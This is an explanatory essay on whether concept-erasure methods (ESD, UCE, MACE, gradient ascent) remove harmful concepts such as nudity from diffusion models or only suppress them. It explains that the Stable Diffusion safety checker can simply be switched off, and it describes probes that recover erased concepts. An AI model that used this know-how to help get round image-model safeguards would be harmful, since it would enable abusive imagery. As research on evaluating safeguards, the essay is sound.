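# Has a text-to-image model lost a harmful concept, or only stopped showing it?

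## How text-to-image models work and where harmful images can be blocked

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Research on erasing concepts from these models deals mostly with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. Developers train them on billions of captioned images from the web, and the models learn much that their developers would rather leave out, including nudity, gore, the faces of real people, and the styles of living painters.

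Since 2023, researchers have tried to remove individual concepts from trained text-to-image models. A concept can be an object, a person, a style, or a kind of content such as nudity. Concept erasure means changing a trained model, or the way it runs, so that it stops producing the chosen concept but still produces others. A model that no longer draws the concept on request may have lost it, or may still be able to draw it when given some other input. Telling these apart requires some understanding of how a prompt becomes a picture, because the model has several parts and a concept can be stored in more than one of them.

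### From prompt to picture

This section uses Stable Diffusion as its example because most of the research does. Stability AI released it to the public on 22 August 2022 (PetaPixel, *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public*, 2022). *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced its design, which combines three networks: a text encoder, a denoiser, and an autoencoder that compresses images and reconstructs them.

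Given the prompt "a cat on a red sofa", the text encoder turns the words into an embedding, a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The encoder is a network called CLIP that had already learned to match captions with images. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the fact sheet the developers published with the weights, the encoder stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained.

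The program then fills a latent with random noise. A latent is the compressed form in which the autoencoder stores an image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 values, and its latent is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, or 16,384 values. The denoiser receives the latent, the number of the current step and the embedding, and estimates which part of the latent is noise. The program subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the cleaner latent back in. After about fifty rounds, the decoding half of the autoencoder turns the latent into a picture of a cat on a sofa.

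The denoiser learns everything it can depict by repeatedly estimating the noise added to captioned images. Developers compress a training image, add known noise ε to get a noisy latent z at step t, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − e(z, t, c)‖², where e is the denoiser's estimate of the noise and c is the embedding of the caption.

At generation time a further device makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed running the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerating the difference:

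prediction = e(empty) + w × [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

Suppose the empty prompt gives 0.2 for one number in the latent and the real prompt gives 0.5. With w = 0 the prediction is 0.2, so the prompt has no effect. With w = 1 it is 0.5. With w = 7.5, the value in the sample code on the CompVis card, it is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, far above both estimates. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight that is smaller by one, so 7.5 here is 6.5 in their notation.) The empty prompt gives a usable estimate only if the denoiser has had some training without text, so version 1.4's developers dropped the caption 10% of the time in its last phase of training.

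The same formula can steer an image away from an unwanted concept if the estimate for that concept replaces the estimate for the empty prompt. This is called a negative prompt. If the estimates for the prompt and the unwanted concept are both 0.5, the bracket is zero and nothing is exaggerated.

The embedding enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query from the current content of each patch of the latent, and a key and a value from the embedding of each word. It scores each patch's query against all the keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted average of the values for that patch. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. In a patch where an ear is forming, "cat" might get a weight of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2, and the other words the remaining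 0.1.

Only these layers use the prompt. The others, including the self-attention layers that pass information between patches, use only the picture. The latent is mostly noise at first, so the text is the denoiser's main guide, but the denoiser soon relies mostly on what is already in the picture. Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) showed this in *eDiff-I* by switching prompts partway through generation. Using the second prompt for the last 7% of the steps made no visible difference, using it for the last 30% produced a blend of both prompts, and using it for the last 60% let it override the first. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) proposes leaving the text out after the first few steps to save computation.

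So the denoiser has to learn what cats look like as well as what "cat" means. It must estimate the noise in a half-finished picture of a cat whether or not the caption mentions one. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on erasure, compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features when the word was present, while self-attention contributed in both cases. This is one illustration rather than a measurement, but it points to a recurring difficulty in the subject, which is that an edit can break the link between a word and a picture without changing the layers that can draw the picture.

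### Four places to block an image

*One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) sorts defences by where they act: the training data, the weights, the generation process, or the screening of results. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) and *AEGIS* (2026) use the same four categories. Prompt filters fit most easily with the screening of results, since both operate outside the model.

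The filter shipped with Stable Diffusion is a clear example of blocking images without changing the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes it as a safety classifier "included by default in the overall software package", with settings that users could adjust. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, the filter checks each image after the model has fully generated it. It uses CLIP embeddings to compare the image with a hidden list of unsafe concepts, each with its own hand-set weight. If any concept matches, the user gets a black rectangle instead of the image.

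The safety checker was crude. Boykis (2022) got a black rectangle for a prompt about dolphins, and *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) left the checker out of its measurements because it raised so many false alarms. It also covered only sexual content, as *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* notes, so it didn't block violent images. But its accuracy hardly matters to the question of erasure. The weights are identical with the checker on or off, so anyone who disabled it had the complete model. Gandikota and colleagues observe that disabling it was easy because the code and weights were both public.

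Filters are more reliable on a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers. Users send prompts and receive images but have no access to the weights or the surrounding software, so they cannot delete the filters. They may still find a way past them, as Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) warn in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 is hosted, and *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* describes language models that classify and rewrite its prompts, and several separate detectors for its images. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and retrain the weights, so users can remove a filter whenever they want. Stability AI defends open release in *Stable Safety* on the ground that researchers and authorities can look inside the model. That is a fair point here, because many of the tests of erasure need this access.

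Blocking during generation also leaves the weights unchanged. Negative prompts are one form of it. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the standard research example, uses the denoiser's own estimate of unsafe content to steer each step away from it, so it needs no external classifier. The method works only if the model still holds the concept, because without a usable estimate for nudity, for example, there would be no direction to steer away from. Many papers count such steering as erasure, and work on it continues, for instance in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026). But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the steering.

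Filtering the training data looks like the most thorough approach, since a model cannot learn from images it was never trained on. Meyer (2022) reports that Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, barely three months after the first version. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, argued that no critic could explain why a published model should contain both sexual content and images of children, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. Gandikota and colleagues put the computation required at 150,000 GPU-hours, the figure CompVis also gives for version 1.

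They then ran both versions on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a test set of real users' prompts introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 (about 17%) and 417 from version 2.0 (about 9%). *MACE* (2024) calls the improvement from version 1.4 to 2.1, which was similarly filtered, minor, and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also found that 2.1 could still generate nudity. Such a model still learns from any sexual images that slip past the data filter, and perhaps it can also piece together sexual content from what it learned from permitted images. Mostaque pointed out that users could train sexual content back in.

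The remaining option is to change the weights of a finished model, through a short round of further training or by direct calculation, and publish the altered file. This suits open-weight models because the file has no separate safeguard for users to turn off. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that their method removes concepts permanently and that even users with the weights cannot get around it. As late as February 2026, *AEGIS* held that fine-tuning can "fundamentally remove" unwanted concepts. But the edit may have destroyed what the denoiser had stored, or it may only have stopped ordinary prompts from reaching it, and the images that ordinary prompts produce look much the same in either case. We know from the design of filters and steering that they leave the concept in the model, but somebody has to test whether edited weights still contain it.

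### What researchers test, and on which model

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covers eleven categories of harmful content from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E, including hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual images. Erasure research concentrates on nudity but also covers the likenesses of real people and protected artistic styles. Sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely in January 2024, and several artists have sued the makers of Stable Diffusion.

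Researchers cannot freely collect and test sexual abuse imagery of children, because in many places even viewing it is a crime. Qu and colleagues state that their collection contains none, and they labelled every image themselves to avoid exposing anyone else. Legal material also requires precautions. *All but One* (2023), which worked on nudity, reports that its team consulted their review board and that all members were over 21 and trained in handling the results.

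Most experiments therefore use harmless stand-ins such as cats, cars or the style of Van Gogh. Researchers can publish the resulting images and count them with an ordinary image classifier. Harmful content is harder to count. To show that a model no longer produces hateful images, for example, researchers must first be able to recognise them reliably. Qu and colleagues scored existing safety classifiers by F1, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. The human annotators also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance.

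A cat is an easy case because it has clear edges and one obvious name. Nudity appears even when the prompt never mentions it, so Gandikota and colleagues edited different layers for nudity than for a named artist's style. A method's success at removing cats is therefore weak evidence that it can remove violence or hate. Failure is probably stronger evidence, since there is little reason to trust a method with vaguer concepts if it cannot remove a cat.

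Researchers usually test erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is a very old model by 2026. Its weights are public, and Stability AI says it runs in 6.9 gigabytes of video memory, which a gaming card can supply. Its training data "contains adult material", according to the model card, so there is something to erase. Results on it can also be compared with earlier work, as when *MACE* started from version 1.4 and reused an earlier paper's nudity test. A team that moves to a newer model has to run all the rival methods again on it.

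Erasure methods written for one denoiser need changes or a full redesign before they fit another, as Kim and Qi (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor model with a denoiser three times larger and a second text encoder. Newer models replace the old denoiser with a transformer, and *SHIFT* (2026) finds that existing erasure methods take a lot of computation to run on modern models or need adapting first. There is therefore much more evidence about version 1.4, a model from 2022, than about the models people now use, and a failure rate measured on version 1.4 is a poor predictor of theirs.

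## What it means to say that a concept has been removed

A developer who says that an edited model has lost the concept of nudity could be making any of three claims. The weakest is suppression, which means that the model produces no nudity from a stated list of prompts. A stronger claim is resistance to recovery, which means that people with a stated kind of access, such as the ability to alter the model's activations or retrain its weights, still cannot make it produce nudity. The strongest is removal, which means that the model no longer holds any information it could use to produce nudity.

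Erasure papers mostly measure suppression, and even that is hard to establish. Suppose a team generates 1,000 images and a perfect detector finds nudity in none of them. If the true rate were 0.3%, the team would still get 1,000 clean images about one time in twenty. The test therefore shows only that the rate is probably no higher than about 0.3%, or 3,000 images in a million, for prompts like those tested.

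Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, put this dependence on the list into a formula. Let T be the set of images that show the concept, C the set of prompts that an erasure method targets, and p(x | c) the probability that the model produces image x from prompt c. Erasure methods typically aim for this condition:

p(x in T | c) = 0 for every prompt c in C

If C contains "a cat on a sofa" and a few hundred similar prompts, a model can meet the condition and still draw a cat from "a small pet that purrs and chases mice". It may also draw a cat from "a cat on a sofa" again after a little retraining. Liu and Zhang hold that a concept is not genuinely removed if some small change to the weights, together with some change to the prompt, makes the probability of T positive again. They used short rounds of retraining to bring concepts back in this way. They call their claim a proposition,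 but it is closer to a definition of genuine removal, and it depends heavily on what counts as a small change.

### Removing data and suppressing output

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish two goals that people often confuse: removing the effect of particular training data from a model, and suppressing certain content in its outputs. Their "removal" concerns data, so it is narrower than the removal of a concept. They think nobody can remove "Spiderman" from a trained model in this sense, because the concept is a pattern learned across many images, not a single entry that can be deleted.

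The two goals serve different people. Someone who never agreed to the use of their photographs may ask for deletion under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Suppressing their face in the outputs may not resolve a complaint about the training. In other cases the law requires suppression. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that Google should hide certain search results on request, without necessarily requiring it to delete the stored data. Bogen and colleagues suspect that interested parties often really care about outputs.

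Information about a concept may stay in a model's weights after the concept stops appearing in its outputs. Conversely, a model may generate something resembling the deleted data by generalising from what is left. Suppressing a concept can even require keeping information about it. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise Spider-Man, so the whole system retains the concept even if the image model has lost it.

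Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative models, including those that edit the weights, as output suppression. Such methods make the unwanted content less likely but don't guarantee that the model can never produce it. The lack of a guarantee is hard to reconcile with some erasure papers' claims of permanent removal, though it doesn't show that a particular edit failed.

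### Steering away from a concept, or making it unlikely

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways an edit might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides the denoiser, so a request for a church produces a different picture. In destruction-based removal, the edit leaves the guidance working but lowers the model's probability of producing a church, even with an empty prompt.

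By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given a prompt is proportional to how often the model produces that kind of image with no prompt, multiplied by how well the prompt fits it. Suppose 1% of a model's images show a church when the prompt is empty, and the prompt "a church" has a fit of 0.9 with those images and 0.001 with all others. Church images then make up 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00099), or about 90%, of the output for that prompt.

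Suppose an avoidance edit cuts the fit between the word and churches by a factor of 10,000, from 0.9 to 0.00009. A destruction edit cuts the share of churches among images from an empty prompt by the same factor, from one in a hundred to one in a million. Either way, churches fall to about 0.09% of the images from the prompt "a church", and no number of images from that prompt would distinguish the two edits. The difference appears with an empty prompt, where the model with the avoidance edit still draws a church once in every hundred images.

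The two models imply different results in later tests. After an avoidance edit, the church should come back when something other than the usual prompt steers generation towards it, such as a picture that already contains part of a church, a specially learned embedding, or extra noise that pushes the denoiser off its normal path. The self-attention layers can continue a half-drawn church without the word, much as they did with the car in Gandikota and colleagues' example. After a destruction edit, all of these approaches should fail or work badly. There should also be more damage to chapels and cathedrals, which share most of their features with churches. Lu and colleagues ran tests along these lines and concluded that most existing erasure methods rely on avoidance.

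Real edits may do some of both, and evidence of destruction would not prove removal. A model can have a low probability of generating a concept and still hold a good deal of information about it in its weights. For instance, an edit could steer the denoiser away from churches under the empty prompt as well, which would look like destruction in this test but leave the model's ability to draw churches largely intact.

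### Comparison with a model that never had the concept

Strict removal is hard even to define for a concept made of familiar parts. A model that can draw horses and stripes has most of what it needs to draw a zebra, even if its training images included none. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem in chemistry, where formulas for toxic molecules can be worked out from what schools teach.

A relative standard avoids this problem by comparing the edited model with a second model trained on the same data without the zebras, to see how much help each needs to draw one. If the edited model needs as much help as the one trained without zebras, it makes little sense to say that it still holds the concept. Unlearning researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", and two papers from 2026 apply it outside text-to-image models.

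*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares edited image classifiers with a population of retrained ones. Using a population makes sense because chance in training can make two models trained on identical data behave differently. The edited classifiers often looked successful when judged by their outputs, but their internal representations remained far from those of the retrained models.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measures how far a model's predictions are from those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. It uses KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Methods that restored the model's earlier behaviour on the unwanted data ended at about 2 to 4, while methods that only pushed the model away from that data ended at about 5 to 7. The second group made the data far less likely than it was for a model that had never seen it. Similarly, a model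 that avoids churches unusually strongly differs from one that never learned about them, so a recovery rate of zero may not be the right target if the aim is removal.

For text-to-image models this comparison is rarely available, mainly because of the cost. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) probably came closest in *Opt-In Art*, where they trained a model almost entirely without art. They filtered a collection of photographs by caption and image content, leaving about 9 million. They then trained a new autoencoder and denoiser, and replaced CLIP, which may have absorbed artistic styles from its own training images, with a text encoder trained only on text. The work took 11,432 hours on A100 processors, less than a tenth of what Stable Diffusion 1.4 needed. A manual check of 10,000 images found art in 315 before filtering and in about 70 afterwards.

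Even this model is a poor match for version 1.4, which was trained on about 600 million images and uses a different text encoder. If the two respond differently to a test, the art may not be the cause. A proper comparison would require repeating the full training run for each erased concept. An alternative that takes less training is to add a new concept to a model, erase it, and compare the result with the model before the addition. But a concept added in a short round of training may be easier to remove than one learned from millions of images.

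Someone also has to decide which images to leave out. The training data for a model without Spider-Man could omit the comics and films but keep photographs of children in Halloween costumes. Bogen and colleagues show that CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can draw something very like Mickey Mouse. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, but they do include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Stable Diffusion 2.0 would be an unreliable reference for the same reason, since it still produced nudity after Stability AI had filtered its training data.

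The starting point of the retraining matters too. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took an image classifier pretrained on a very large collection of photographs and trained it further to sort pictures into ten classes. For their "retrained" reference model, they left birds out of this second stage only. The model recognised none of the test birds, but when they inserted bird-related activations from the original classifier, accuracy rose to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They conclude that the features of birds survived from the earlier stage. This is plausible, but they multiplied the inserted differences by ten, and the insertion itself may have supplied part of what the classifier needed.

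### What a probe can prove

When a probe fails to recover a concept, the failure is evidence only about that probe and others much like it. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to restore concepts by adding a fixed pattern to the activations, and limits its negative results to the pattern and strength tested. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, adding noise brought back a church after two kinds of optimised text input had failed. A failure is also weak evidence unless the same probe works on another model known to contain the concept, because the probe may simply be a poor one.

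Successful probes are harder to interpret, because the probe itself may have supplied the missing information. *PROBE* (2026), which tests text-to-video models, keeps all the weights fixed and learns only a new embedding, and it argues that any recovery therefore "must originate from information already encoded in the frozen parameters". The weights do generate the videos, but the method fits the embedding to reference videos of the concept made by the base model, so the embedding can add information about the concept. For a model that had never seen a zebra, for example, the learned embedding might amount to "a horse with black and white stripes".

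*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) looks for starting noise from which an edited model will reproduce a given picture. In a model with churches erased, it found such noise for a photograph of a church and for the same photograph cut into patches and shuffled. The noise scored 23,050 for the church and 23,890 for the shuffled version, on a scale where lower means more typical noise. The paper treats this as a sign that models may retain erased concepts. It seems more like a reason to doubt the test, because the model could also reproduce the shuffled picture, which it is unlikely to have learned in training.

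Retraining can even teach a style to a model that has seen almost no art. Ren and colleagues gave their nearly art-free model between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists, and it learned to imitate them. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred its version of the style to what Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name. So if an edited model recovers a painter's style after training on twenty paintings, it may have learned the style entirely from those paintings. If retraining on that scale counts as a small change, then under Liu and Zhang's definition the style would not count as genuinely removed even from a model that had hardly seen a painting.

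The same study suggests that prior exposure can still be detected. StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference image, scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 0.22 on the nearly art-free model. If a concept returns much faster or more faithfully in an edited model than in one that never had it, some trace of it probably remained after the edit. Without a model that never had the concept, researchers have to rely on weaker controls. Shi and colleagues compare their pattern with random ones of the same kind, which rules out that any disturbance would bring the concept back. But they take their pattern from the base model, so the pattern itself may carry the concept, and they leave that explanation open.

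Recovering a concept is better evidence that the model retained it when the probe supplies less information about it. Recovering churches from the original prompt with some added random noise is strong evidence, because the noise contains nothing about churches. Recovering them from a picture that already shows half a church is much weaker evidence. The source of the information doesn't matter for a claim that the model resists attempts to recover the concept. That claim is false if people with the stated access can get the concept out of the model, even if they had to supply much of it themselves.

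## How erasure methods change a model

An erasure method edits a model to meet a measurable objective, and the model can often meet it while retaining information about how the concept looks. The method's design is therefore worth checking first in any claim of erasure. It shows which layers could have changed, what signal changed them, and whether a model that retained this information would have met the objective. But an edit may remove more than its objective requires, so a weak design casts doubt on a claim of erasure without disproving it.

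Most current work builds on a few methods published in 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* still used Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing, both from 2023, among its baselines.

### Training a model against its own predictions

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs no images of the concept, only its name. The developer makes two copies of the base model, freezes one and trains the other. At each training step, the copy in training produces a half-finished picture from the concept's name. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The two estimates give a training target:

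target = e(empty) − n × [e(concept) − e(empty)]

Here n sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the concept's name as a prompt, and 0.8 with it. With n = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4. Training adjusts the edited copy's weights to shrink the squared difference between its prediction for the concept's name and this target. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 adjustments.

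The formula is classifier-free guidance with a negative guidance scale, so ESD builds into the model's weights roughly the effect a negative prompt has on a single image. Guidance at generation time amplifies this effect. If the edited model predicts −0.4 for the concept prompt and still predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt, guidance with w = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3, whereas the base model would have given 4.7.

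Gandikota and colleagues derived this target from a more ambitious goal. They wanted the probability of every image x to fall according to how well the concept c describes it:

P_edited(x) ∝ P_base(x) / P_base(c | x)ⁿ

A model that fitted this formula would rarely draw a church, even with an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues call this "destruction". But the training loss only covers predictions made with the concept's name as the prompt, so in principle a model could reach a loss of zero while responding to every other prompt as it did before, including the empty prompt and other descriptions of a church.

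A model would need knowledge of the concept to fit the target perfectly. The target of −0.4 is as far below 0.2 as 0.8 is above it, and a model with no information about churches could not reliably find the direction opposite to a church. This conclusion comes from the training objective, not from measurements of edited models, and real training stops well short of a perfect fit.

Of ESD's two main versions, ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and ESD-u trains only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase Van Gogh, his style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u cut the number of images flagged for nudity from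 796 to 134.

Anyone assessing a model edited with ESD should find out which version the developer used, because ESD-x leaves the self-attention layers unchanged. Later papers don't always describe ESD reliably. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) says that ESD-u trains all the parameters, and *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD as modifying cross-attention.

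ESD-u can change the layers that draw the concept, but its loss still doesn't require removing the concept from them. Its results varied by object. After Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", an image classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures, down from 73.8%. The edit had often removed the crosses and left the building. Erasing "French horn" worked much better, reducing recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but accuracy on nine other objects fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Raising n from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but also increased the drop in accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

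Even ESD-x can affect more than the exact words in its training prompt. Gandikota and colleagues applied it to five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted the edited models with the tower's real name. The base model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, so the edit carried over to the name, but only partly.

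Concept Ablation (2023) trains the model to respond to "Van Gogh" as the frozen copy responds to a broader term such as "painting". If the frozen copy gives 0.3 for "painting", the target is 0.3. Kim and Qi treat this matching as the general form of erasure by fine-tuning. A model could meet this objective by losing Van Gogh's style completely, or by keeping the style and treating his name as a synonym for "painting". Instead of using a substitute term, Forget-Me-Not (2023) pushes the attention scores for the concept's words towards zero so that the denoiser ignores them, according to *EMMA*.

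Later methods have extended ESD in several ways. *CRCE* (2025) starts from ESD's loss but criticises it for ignoring concepts related to the target. Receler and AdvUnlearn add adversarial training, in which the developer looks for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model against those too. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as a reward to maximise and applies it to flow-matching models, a newer type of model related to diffusion models. It includes ESD as a baseline.

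### Rewriting cross-attention with a formula

ESD needs a training run for each edit. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the run with a direct calculation that takes less than a minute. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn word embeddings into keys and values. Call one of these matrices W₀ before the edit and W after it. UCE chooses the W that minimises

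Σ_E ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖W·cⱼ − W₀·cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over E, the list of concepts to erase. It pulls the output for each erased embedding cᵢ towards a replacement vᵢ, which is what the original matrix gives for some other text. To erase an artist's name, the replacement might be the output for "art". For nudity, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used the output for an empty prompt. The second sum runs over P, a list of concepts to preserve, and keeps their outputs near the original values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

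W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings cover every direction in the embedding space. To guarantee this, UCE also preserves the outputs along each coordinate axis. With weight λ, these terms add λW₀ to the first bracket and λ times the identity matrix to the second, which regularises W towards its old values.

A toy case, with numbers invented for illustration, shows what the formula does. Take three embeddings of length one at right angles to each other: the name of a concept, a neutral word, and a description of the concept that is not on the list for erasure. Let W₀ be a single row of numbers that gives the strength with which each embedding evokes the concept, with 10 for the name, 0 for the neutral word and 9 for the description. The edit maps the name to the neutral word's 0, with λ = 0.1 and no other concepts to preserve.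 Because the embeddings don't overlap, the formula treats each one separately:

- **Name:** (0 + 0.1 × 10) / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91
- **Neutral word:** (0.1 × 0) / 0.1 = 0
- **Description:** (0.1 × 9) / 0.1 = 9

The name has lost about nine-tenths of its strength, and would have lost all of it without the regulariser. The description works exactly as before, but a test that used only the name would make the erasure look nearly perfect.

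Real embeddings overlap, so the edit also affects text other than the name. In the toy case, it lowers the strength of any text by 9.09 times that text's overlap with the name, so a description with an overlap of 0.3 would fall from 9 to about 6.3. UCE can therefore weaken synonyms that nobody listed, but it can also weaken harmless concepts with overlapping embeddings, which is why it needs a list of concepts to preserve.

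UCE's published results are consistent with an edit tied to particular words. On the ten objects from the ESD experiments, UCE reduced average recognition of the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6%, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. For churches it fell to 8.4%. On I2P, UCE did worse than ESD-u, reducing nudity by 49% compared with 64%. (The earlier ESD paper gives 83% for ESD-u on the same prompts, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.) The object test used prompts that name the object, while many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. A word-specific edit should therefore do better on the object test than on I2P. The two tests differ in other ways too, so this is only a likely explanation.

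UCE changes what certain words contribute to the denoiser and leaves every layer outside cross-attention identical to the base model's. Its objective contains no images or noise estimates, so it doesn't justify placing UCE among methods that remove "the knowledge of unwanted concepts from the model weights", as Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues do. They erased 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, but quality fell sharply at 500.

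UCE generalises TIME, an earlier formula for changing a model's default assumptions, such as the colour of roses. *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends this approach by applying the update repeatedly, which produces a sparse matrix, where many entries are zero. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, so it isn't limited to old versions of Stable Diffusion.

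### Erasing many concepts with MACE

Editing a concept's name can fail to remove the concept, because the rest of the prompt can carry it too. The text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of a puppy" the embeddings of the words around "puppy" also contain information about puppies. When *MACE* replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

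MACE (mass concept erasure) first changes the keys and values of words that appear alongside the target, using a formula much like UCE's. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, the other words get the keys they would have had if the prompt had said "sky" instead of "airplane". This step doesn't change the keys of "airplane" itself, to avoid affecting other concepts that share the word.

MACE then trains a small add-on for each concept, using a technique called LoRA. A LoRA stores a change to a large matrix as the product of two much thinner ones, so it has few numbers to train. The base model supplies the training data by generating eight images of the concept. A segmentation program marks where the concept appears in each image, and developers add noise to the images and pass them through the denoiser. The loss is the sum of the squared attention weights that the marked patches give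 to the concept's words:

Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

A is the attention map for a word, M is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them cell by cell. If the patches that show an airplane give the word "airplane" a weight of 0.7, training pushes that weight towards zero.

Most of this training uses moderate amounts of noise and leaves out the earliest stage of generation. *MACE* argues that a portrait begins as a vague face that could belong to anyone and gains its identity later. Changing the early steps to erase the actor Paul Walker could therefore damage images of other people named Paul. A final formula merges the separate add-ons into one set of matrices, so MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once.

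*MACE* describes the outcome as "eliminating the information of undesirable concepts". But it edits only the key and value matrices that UCE edits. Its LoRA stage trains the denoiser on pictures of the concept, though the loss only reduces the denoiser's attention to the word for the concept. A model could reach a loss of zero and still turn a noisy airplane into a clean one by using the layers that process only the image. *MACE* is more thorough than an edit to the name alone, since it also covers the other words in the prompt. It is harder to transfer to new models than UCE because, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, it relies on the denoising schedule of diffusion models and can't run on autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece.

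### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Ordinary training lowers the error in the model's noise estimates. Gradient ascent raises it for images of the unwanted concept, by moving the weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights + r × gradient of ‖ε − e(z, t, c)‖²

Here r is the size of the step, and the training signal is a set of captioned pictures of the concept. Developers can apply the step to any layers. Cywiński and Deja (2025) write in *SAeUron* that most existing methods, including ESD, build on the idea of negative gradients for unwanted samples. That description fits ESD only loosely, because ESD lowers an error measured against a reversed target.

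Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its error in predicting noise, and that error has no upper limit. If the true noise is 0.5, estimates of 3 and −2 count as equally good, and an estimate of 10 is better than either. Training therefore has no natural end point, and it can ruin the model unless developers stop early or add a term that protects other images. SalUn (2024) limits the damage by changing only the weights that matter most for the concept, and Selective Amnesia (2023) does so by training the model towards substitute images.

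Gradient ascent comes closer than UCE or MACE to targeting what the model knows about images, because it makes the denoiser perform badly on pictures of the concept. But it doesn't require the model to lose that knowledge. If every training picture has a caption that names the concept, the model can raise its error by responding wrongly to the name. A model that lacked the concept also probably wouldn't have such a large error. For example, a model that had never seen a church would probably remove noise from a picture of one fairly well, since it would know about walls, windows and roofs.

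Task vectors turn the procedure round. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, describe a method from 2024 that first fine-tunes the denoiser to make the concept stronger, and then shifts the weights the other way:

edited weights = base weights − a × (fine-tuned weights − base weights)

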